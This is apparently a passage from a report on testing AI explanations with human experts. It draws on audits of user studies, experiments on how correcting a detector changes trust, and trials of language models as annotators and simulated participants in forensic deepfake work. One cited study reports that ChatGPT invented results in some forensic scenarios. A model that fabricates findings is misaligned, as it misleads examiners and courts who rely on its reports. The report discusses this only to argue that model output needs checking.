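| Miller and colleagues | 17 on-topic items from a 2017 reading list | Reading the papers | 24% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, 2014–2020 | Reading the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on any aspect of XAI | Searching abstracts, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |
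| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | Questions to a language model | 11% |

Differences in how auditors count papers could alone produce gaps this large. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, of which 400 introduce a method and 600 apply existing ones. Eighty of the 400 include a user study, and none of the 600 do. Only eight of those 80 mention the study in the abstract in words that match the auditor's search terms. An auditor who reads only the papers that introduce a method will report 20%, one who reads all 1,000 will report 8%, and one who relies on the search will report 0.8%.

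The fall from 22% to 11% is also weak evidence that user studies have become rarer. Nauta and colleagues included the vision and language conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues still found rates of about 20%. A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at large AI conferences test their explanations on people. The share that tested them on domain experts, 5% for all fields combined, is more relevant to a forensic laboratory.

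### Who takes part

A user study can also be too weak to support its conclusion. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with a human study. Of these, 13 did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, workplace or relationship to the authors. Many recruited college students, although the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists. Some that did recruit specialists had only two or three.

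The questions were often no better. Some studies only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic, that almost any competent explanation would beat.

Other reviews describe similar gaps. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 57 reported participants' knowledge of the subject matter and 34 reported their knowledge of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) says that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and that most of those that measure expertise rely on self-ratings. It recommends reporting years of experience, job role and certifications instead. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) tabulates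 earlier studies, including one evaluation with five experts on brain-computer interfaces and another with "clinicians", for which no number is given.

Medical studies more often recruit domain experts. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), all but seven of the studies primarily involved people with formal medical knowledge, and the average study had 34.5 participants. But of 116 groups of participants, only nine were known to understand both the subject matter and AI. The real number may be higher, because most studies did not assess what their participants knew about AI.

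Individual studies varied widely around that average, from one participant to 262. Studies of medical images tend to be small. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a review in which studies averaged 8.3 participants and the largest had 21. They found two larger studies, with 60 and 77 participants, though not all of the 60 were medical professionals.

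Researchers who recruit online can run much more controlled experiments. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and set the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. This design can separate the effect of a faulty explanation from differences between people. However, the participants were members of the public with a university degree, who were paid £3 for about 20 minutes.

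*CoAX* (2026) measured understanding by having people predict which of two labels an AI would choose, with and without an explanation. This is a better test than asking people whether they understand, because a prediction can be checked. The study kept 335 participants and excluded another 165 who failed a simple comprehension check, so its results describe only the two thirds of recruits who could follow the interface. That may be reasonable for a study of how understanding works, but a court could not exclude jurors because they misread a heat map.

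### What a few experts can show

Small groups of experts are good at revealing problems. If a display would confuse 30% of examiners, there is an 83% chance that it will confuse at least one of five. This is why the sessions with ProtoExplorer's five experts were useful.

Measuring a benefit takes far more data. Suppose examiners are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% of the time with one. Researchers would need about 300 judgements with explanations and 300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, assuming the judgements are independent. Five examiners could supply them by judging 120 clips each, which would take each person six hours at three minutes per clip. Researchers would learn about those five people, but other examiners might respond differently.

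Experts who helped build a system are also less independent judges of it. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on visual tools that let people apply their knowledge to a machine-learning model. Most of the developers had consulted experts about the design, usually machine-learning experts rather than specialists in the subject matter. In several cases, the same small group later evaluated the tool. In three papers, the authors were the experts.

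All 52 papers included a case study in which someone used the tool to learn something about a model. Often an expert's approval was the main evidence that the insight was useful. Only 19 papers described or measured what happened to the model after someone acted on an insight, and only eight measured how well users performed. In 15 papers, the actions were hypothetical, such as changes that an expert or the authors said they could make.

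Subramonyam and Hullman accept that case studies are a sensible way to explore a new design, but they object when papers go on to make general claims about the value of human knowledge. A case study can show that a tool helped once, but to show that it usually helps, researchers have to try it on many cases and compare the results with what experts achieve without it. Their sample was selective, because they chose papers that emphasised human expertise and analysed 52 of the 76 that qualified. However, evidence about the expert's contribution matters most in papers of this kind.

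An expert's confidence is also poor evidence of understanding. Suh and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on system validation by Siu, Leahy and Mann, which found that domain experts can be "vastly overconfident" in their understanding of explanation methods they helped to create. Siu co-authored both papers, so the citation is not independent support. Still, the finding is a good reason to test experts by having them make predictions, as *CoAX* did with the public, instead of asking them whether an explanation makes sense.

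Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used XAI methods, most of them academics. To evaluate whether their explanations were correct, 12% had run a user study and 44% had compared them with expert knowledge, although agreement with an expert mainly shows that an explanation is plausible. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

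### What correcting a model does to the person

Most of the studies in these audits have people rate or use an explanation, and fewer have people correct one. In their catalogue of the automated measures that 361 papers used to evaluate explanations, Nauta and colleagues list only two papers that measured whether explanations improve after human feedback.

One of the four papers that Miller and colleagues credited with human testing was an early exception. In it, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues published principles in 2015 for "explanatory debugging", in which a program explains its predictions to users, who then correct the explanations. EluciDebug, the email sorter described earlier, takes this approach. Its users are experts on their own email and can change the weight of each word directly. An examiner marking a heat map cannot do that, so success with email would not show that the examiner's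 corrections work.

Correcting a system can also change what a person thinks of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied this with 153 online workers and a simulated face detector. Participants saw three rounds of 30 images with boxes around the supposed faces and said whether each result was right. In half the conditions, they were also asked to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections. A 45-second pause between rounds made the supposed update more believable.

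The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, and nothing the participants did could change them. Every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images, but the errors fell in different rounds.

| Version of the system | Accuracy in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Getting worse | 90% | 80% | 70% |

People who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate in general, even when it was improving. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system improved after the corrections and fall if it did not. The number of errors was the same for everyone, so it cannot explain the difference. Perhaps people who have to repair a mistake remember it better than people who only report it.

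In this first experiment, the participants who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed the system was learning from them, so either difference could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested the two separately. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference, but correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, as in the first experiment. Participants in every group also thought the system was getting worse over time, although its accuracy never changed.

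Two further experiments used a program that identified the topic of a text. Participants corrected it by changing the list of words most relevant to the topic, which is much closer to correcting an explanation. This time, making corrections had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the program was improving, but its accuracy had again stayed the same.

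Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of task. Whether a box contains a face has a right answer, while which words in a paragraph matter most is partly a matter of opinion. They suggest that changing the boxes draws attention to the system's mistakes, whereas changing the words feels more like adapting the program to one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in material, since one used images and boxes and the others used text and words. A stronger test would use the same images throughout and vary only whether the correction had a right answer.

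Their explanation would also help reconcile earlier findings. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct its errors, and other research in which too much control increased mental effort and made people less engaged. Wanting to use a system is different from believing it is accurate, so a person might well prefer a detector they can correct while underestimating how often it is right.

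Forensic corrections probably include both kinds of task. Whether a website logo is part of a face has a clear answer, but examiners could reasonably disagree about whether the jaw or the hairline matters more. Marking logos all day might lead an examiner to underestimate a good detector and start to overrule its correct answers. The same examiner might wrongly believe that the detector had improved after a day of adjusting which parts of the face count. The participants in these experiments were not examiners, and the original experiment took them only about 14 minutes, so either effect could be weaker or stronger in a forensic laboratory.

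The false impression of improvement is the more worrying result for a correction loop, because examiners' impressions are often the easiest evidence to collect. If a laboratory asked its examiners whether the detector had improved, they could sincerely say yes even when retraining had achieved nothing.

These experiments tested real people with a system that could not learn, while the benchmarks of correction methods used networks that did learn, but from scripts or existing annotations instead of live users. Each kind of experiment isolates its half of the loop well, but neither can show what happens when a fallible person corrects a model and the model changes in response.

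An experiment could test both parts together by giving each examiner a separate copy of a working detector to correct. The researchers would randomly choose half of the examiners and retrain their copies on their corrections. They would retrain the other copies for the same time without the corrections. The examiners would agree to this in advance but would not know which group they were in. After each round, each examiner would estimate their copy's accuracy, and the researchers would measure it on clips of known origin from another source. With 20 examiners giving five hours each, this would take 100 hours of expert time, so several laboratories would probably have to share the work.

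## Using language models in the expert's place

A shortage of expert time limits both the correction loop and the experiments that could test it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might take over part of the work, and many can now interpret images as well as text. A laboratory could use a model to extract its examiners' knowledge from their past decisions and pass it on to less experienced staff. It could also have a model mark heat maps instead of an examiner, or test explanations on models instead of human participants. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model that writes good advice for beginners may still be poor at spotting confounders or predicting how people will interpret a heat map.

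### Extracting knowledge from past decisions

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An examiner may see at once that a face looks wrong without being able to list the signs. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. It is a problem for any method that relies on experts to state their rules, such as the drug-testing company's decision tree. Past decisions might reveal some of what the experts leave out.

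*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 conversations between tutors and young schoolchildren. Each ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative reply. They asked GPT-4o to work out how the experts think and write it down as steps. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

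People who had never tutored mathematics then read one version of the guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored than the novices', averaged over usefulness and caring.

| Guidance the novices read | Novices | Experts' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
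| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps the model drew from the conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps the model drew from the conversations, in any number | 91 | −0.09 |

The guidance in the last row left a gap 0.517 points smaller than the experts' own guidance did (p < 0.01). Most of the difference came from caring, where the gap was 0.818 points smaller. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

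Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, but the form of the guidance may explain much of the result. Under the experts' framework, the tutor chooses from long lists of error types, strategies and intentions, while the model's best version is a list of eight plain instructions. The second is to acknowledge the child's effort, which a beginner can do immediately. The model's advantage disappeared when it had to fit its guidance into three steps.

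Experts can also easily explain how to encourage a child. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General tips from two university teaching websites made its replies at least as caring as the guidance drawn from conversations did. But that guidance made the replies more useful than the tips did, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the model had extracted something specific to mathematics. It is unclear whether the experts could have explained it themselves.

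GPT-4o's scores are also less reliable for usefulness than for caring. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but 0.54 for usefulness (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In forensic work, the equivalent of usefulness matters far more than the equivalent of caring.

Tutoring records also reveal more than forensic reports do. A transcript contains almost everything the tutor saw and said, while a forensic report mainly records the examiner's conclusions and may not mention a region they looked at and dismissed. A reader can also recognise a good reply to a child from the text, but nobody can tell from a report whether the clip was really fake. Laboratories seldom learn the truth about real cases, so a model trained on their reports would reproduce the examiners' shared mistakes along with their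 skill.

Having too few examples could also be a problem. With only one to three conversations, GPT-4o's guidance gave unstable results near or below the experts' level, and a small laboratory may have few deepfake cases. The laboratory could still ask a model to draft a checklist from past cases, then test whether trainees who use it do better on clips of known origin.

### Letting a program mark the picture

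Automatic masks are already common in research. Satriani and colleagues used stored outlines of people instead of an expert's marks, and newer programs can draw huge numbers of such outlines. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) used one of these programs, SAM3, to outline animals in 34 collections of wildlife photographs, so that researchers could test whether a recognition system relies on the animal or the background. The project accepted 457,238 masks and compared a sample of them with 400 hand-drawn ones. At three minutes per mask, drawing all of them by hand would take almost 23,000 hours, compared with 20 hours for 400.

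Computing time is a minor burden by comparison. For *VIGOR* (2026), which tests whether models look at the right part of a picture, several programs marked the regions for each concept in about 12 hours on a server with eight graphics processors.

An accurate outline can still be a poor correction. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), all five models tested were more accurate with masks from a program trained for the task than with masks from SAM, a general-purpose outlining program. Poor masks can hide features that matter or keep ones that don't. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that earlier research on this kind of training largely overlooked annotation quality.

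A general-purpose program can outline a website logo, and a language model could probably tell that the logo is irrelevant to whether a face is genuine. Neither ability helps much with a blurred jaw, which could be a sign of manipulation or the result of a cheap camera. Models may therefore take over the corrections a trainee could already make, leaving the hard ones to the senior examiner.

### Concept labels from a model and from experts

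More direct comparisons with human annotation exist for concept models. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, to label the concepts in three image datasets. They compared the results with the existing labels. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are present in the images, and recall is the share of the concepts present that the model finds.

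The model Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 on bird photographs, but only 0.18 and 0.64 on computer-drawn shapes, which look much easier. The team suspects that the drawn shapes were too unlike the model's training data. Compressed footage from a suspect's phone could cause the same problem, so a laboratory can't assume that a model that works well on bird photographs will work well on the laboratory's evidence.

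In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined a vision-language model with a small number of human labels. The model measures how similar images are, and the system passes the human labels on to similar images, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The table compares this system with ones that learned from machine labels alone or human labels alone. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

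| Images | Machine labels only (best of three systems) | 340 human-labelled images only | 340 human-labelled images plus the similarity measure | Human labels for all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For skin lesions, labelling 340 images raised the score from 0.42 to 0.67, slightly above that of a conventional concept model trained on labels for all of the roughly 7,000 images. At three minutes per image, the labelling takes 17 hours of expert time instead of about 350. This is the best evidence here that a model can reduce expert work without replacing the expert.

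The result has limits. The human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody measured how long experts took or how they worked with the system. The concepts for skin lesions were the seven lesion types, which are closer to diagnoses than to visible signs such as an uneven border. The system also selects questions by uncertainty, as active learning does, so it may miss mistakes made with high confidence.

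Checking only the final answers would not have revealed the poor labels. On the computer-drawn shapes, one system trained on machine labels scored 0.96 for its answers but only 0.57 for its concepts, so the concepts it gave as reasons were often wrong.

### Marking text and giving reasons

Language models can also mark passages in a text, a task like highlighting the suspicious part of a phishing email. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used them to mark translation errors, factual errors in generated reports, and propaganda techniques. Their annotations matched people's only moderately, but the models made mistakes about as often as skilled online workers and cost a fraction as much.

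Without the detailed guidelines that people had written, the overlap between one model's marks and the reference marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect overlap. Asking the two models in that test to give a reason for each mark had little effect on either. An expert who writes good guidelines may therefore contribute more than one who reads the model's reasons afterwards.

Using language models can save a lot of money, but the reported savings are hard to apply to forensics. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites research in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, labelled text without explaining the labels, for about a twentieth of what hired annotators charged. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), language models highlighted the words that justify a label, after their highlights were compared with human ones on another dataset. The cost of using the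 models still limited one collection to about 6,000 examples. Examiners charge more than online annotators, so a laboratory could save more per case, but a price comparison can't show whether the model's corrections would be as good as theirs.

A model's decision can also be right for the wrong reason, which is the problem the correction loop is meant to fix. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Even the strongest were less than 40% consistent with the reasons people gave, and the paper concludes that models are not yet reliable substitutes for people in this role. If such a model supplied the corrections, it could approve a detector's right answer along with a bad reason for it.

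Human reasons aren't a perfect standard either. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) cites findings that people's written explanations can be subjective and inconsistent, and sometimes make a model perform worse. If a model's reason differs from one examiner's, it may still match another's. To check this, a laboratory would need reasons from several examiners and some cases where it knows the right reason.

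### Simulated participants

To find out which of two explanations helps people more, a developer could show both to a language model and have it do the task human participants would do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated an earlier user study with seven models in place of the people. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, some better than others. *ConSim* (2025) uses simulated users to test concept-based explanations at a scale that would be impractical with people, but describes the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

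*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. For the loan study, they instead checked whether the models were less willing to act on advice that required bigger changes.

| What the original participants did | Average rank correlation with the models |
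|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learned to predict blood alcohol levels | 0.71 |
| Classified cases with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
| Improved a model by changing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rated advice on how to get a refused loan | 0.51 |

The fourth study is the closest to a correction loop. In it, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three sets of explanations to edit a model's training data and then retrained the model. The sets described the data, the model, or both. Explanations of both produced the most accurate models, followed by explanations of the data alone.

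Six of the 14 language models put the three sets in the right order. Another six swapped two neighbouring sets, which gives a correlation of 0.5, and two did worse, with −0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence here, because half of the six possible orders give 0.5 or more. If all 14 models had guessed, two or three would probably have got the order right. The models did better than that, but not by enough to rely on any one of them. A laboratory can't simply choose the newest model, because the two that did worst were recent Claude models, while the small and older GPT-4o mini got the order right.

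Kenny and colleagues explain why a ranking can be right when the scores behind it are wrong. Two badly adjusted thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer if each one's error is similar in both rooms. In the blood alcohol study, people who saw counterfactual explanations (what would have changed the result) were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who saw causal explanations. This order would stay the same if simulated participants scored 20 percentage points too high with both types, but it would reverse if they scored 20 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 23 points too high with causal ones.

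A correct ranking also leaves out much of what a laboratory needs to know. It might show that display A leads to fewer mistakes than display B, but not whether examiners using A would accept one wrong answer in ten or one in two. Querying one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough to recover most of a model's own ranking, which makes the ranking stable but not necessarily correct.

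Having a model do the participants' task is also different from having it rate an explanation. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models wrote explanations meant to teach people a strategy. Other language models rated these explanations highly, but people who studied them learned little.

Simulated participants could still save expert time early in a design. The earlier estimate of 300 judgements per display comes to 15 hours at three minutes each, so comparing six displays would take examiners 90 hours. If simulated participants narrowed the six to two, the examiners would need only 30 hours. The laboratory would risk discarding the display that works best for examiners, but could lower that risk by keeping any display that at least one of several models ranked highly.

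### Using one model to describe another

A heat map shows an examiner which parts of an image influenced a detector's output, but not what the detector's internal units respond to. Automated interpretability uses one model to describe the parts of another in words. The describing model receives inputs that strongly activate a unit and others that don't, and might produce the description "blurred edge along the jaw". Another model receives only that description and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

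Suppose the unit responds equally to a blurred jaw and to the website logo. The table shows six test clips.

| Clip | Actual response | Response predicted from "blurred edge along the jaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred jaw | 8 | 8 |
| Blurred jaw | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Logo only | 8 | 0 |
| Logo only | 8 | 0 |

The description scores a perfect 1 on the first four clips but only 0.5 across all six. A laboratory without logo-only clips would accept a description that omits the confounder, and an examiner would probably find that description convincing.

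In 2023, OpenAI researchers used this method to have GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Both models are now old, so those results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. But they show that a score lets researchers compare human and machine descriptions on the same scale, without asking anyone which sounds better.

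Some concept models use a similar idea. Debole and colleagues describe a design that finds recurring patterns inside an image model and then has a vision-language model name them. Because nobody can specify the concepts in advance, the team had to leave this design out of its comparison with human labels. A forensic examiner would have the same difficulty, since a court may expect an opinion on the eyebrows even if the program has found no pattern there.

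*UNMASK* (2026), a more recent system, searches directly for shortcuts. It gives a language model training texts without their labels and prompts it to find surface patterns that should not matter to the task. In a phishing detector, such a pattern might be an "unsubscribe" link. For each pattern, the model writes a description, a short justification and a line of code that checks any text for it. Another language model then edits texts so that the system can test whether the pattern affects the classifier. This could help with confounders that no examiner has thought of, which are the hardest for a correction loop to find. However, the system works on text, and code that recognises a phrase is much easier to write than code that recognises a trace of video compression.

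### How many expert hours remain

Someone still has to check the model's work. In the earlier time budget, two examiners needed 100 hours to correct 1,000 cases. If a model made the corrections and the examiners checked a random 100 of them, they would need 10 hours.

A sample of 100 can reveal frequent mistakes but is likely to miss rare ones. If the model masks real evidence in 1% of cases, or about ten of the 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample will contain none of them. Even if the examiners find no mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Rare mistakes may not matter much if the detector learns mainly from the correct masks, but they matter if they all concern the same kind of clip, such as dark footage. The laboratory could then check more of the dark clips instead of sampling evenly.

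The examiners should record their own marks on each sampled clip before they see the model's mask, as they should with a detector's output. Otherwise, the check could overstate the model's accuracy.

There is little evidence from forensics itself. In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers on tasks such as finding malware in a copy of a computer's memory. In their results table, they report that the AI missed something unusual and invented results in 11 of 20 scenarios, and that AI and people together succeeded in all 20. But the entries for the 11 failures are identical, some other cells are blank, and researchers from the same laboratory checked the results by hand. The study is a reason to check a model's findings, but laboratories can't use it to decide how many to check.

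### A third contributor

When a language model supplies corrections, a reason can come from the detector, the language model, the examiner who approved it, or a combination of them. Suppose the language model masks a region of 1,000 clips and the examiners check 100. If a defence lawyer asks why the laboratory excluded that region in one of the other 900, no examiner can answer from their own review of the clip. The log of corrections would need to show which masks a person had checked and the language model's version and instructions.

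The model's written reason may not settle the question either. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), a statistical method derived criteria from 4.70 million human judgements, and a language model only put the criteria into words. Some of its reasons were flawed or forced, yet training on them still improved another model, which the paper attributes to the soundness of the underlying human judgements. The improvement is useful to a developer, but for a court it means that a reason can help a model learn without being the reason behind anyone's judgement.

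Using the same language model to correct the heat maps and then judge them would make the problem worse, because its approval would be weak evidence, like that of an examiner who had made the corrections. Cho and colleagues addressed a similar problem by rescoring the replies with a model from another company, and the main results held.

### The case for a logged model

A model is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because a laboratory can start it afresh as often as needed. The laboratory could request a mask both with and without telling the model that the suspect has confessed, and see whether the mask changes. Sunde and Dror could look for such an effect only by comparing groups of examiners. If the model is saved, a defence expert could run the test on the disputed clip itself.

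The argument is strongest when the model contributes a rule that anyone can run. The checks that *UNMASK* produces always give the same answer for the same text, and an expert can read the code and object to it. An examiner's remark that a phrase "looked irrelevant" is much harder to test.

It is less certain that a language model's judgement can be repeated. Cho and colleagues set GPT-4o to vary as little as possible, but identical instructions still produced slightly different guidance. Companies also update the models they offer online, so the version used in a case may no longer exist by the time of the trial. Kenny and colleagues included five models with downloadable weights partly because a laboratory can keep an unchanged copy. They also caution that a model's written reasoning is not a verified account of how it reached its answer. A log can therefore be used to establish what the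 model did and under which conditions, but the reason remains uncertain, much as it does with an examiner.

A laboratory that wanted this advantage would have to keep its own copy of the model, save every instruction and run each correction several times to see how much it varies. It would also have to look for errors that repeated runs would not reveal. A model that mistakes a blurred jaw for a camera fault may do so on every run and in every laboratory that uses it, whereas two examiners might disagree.
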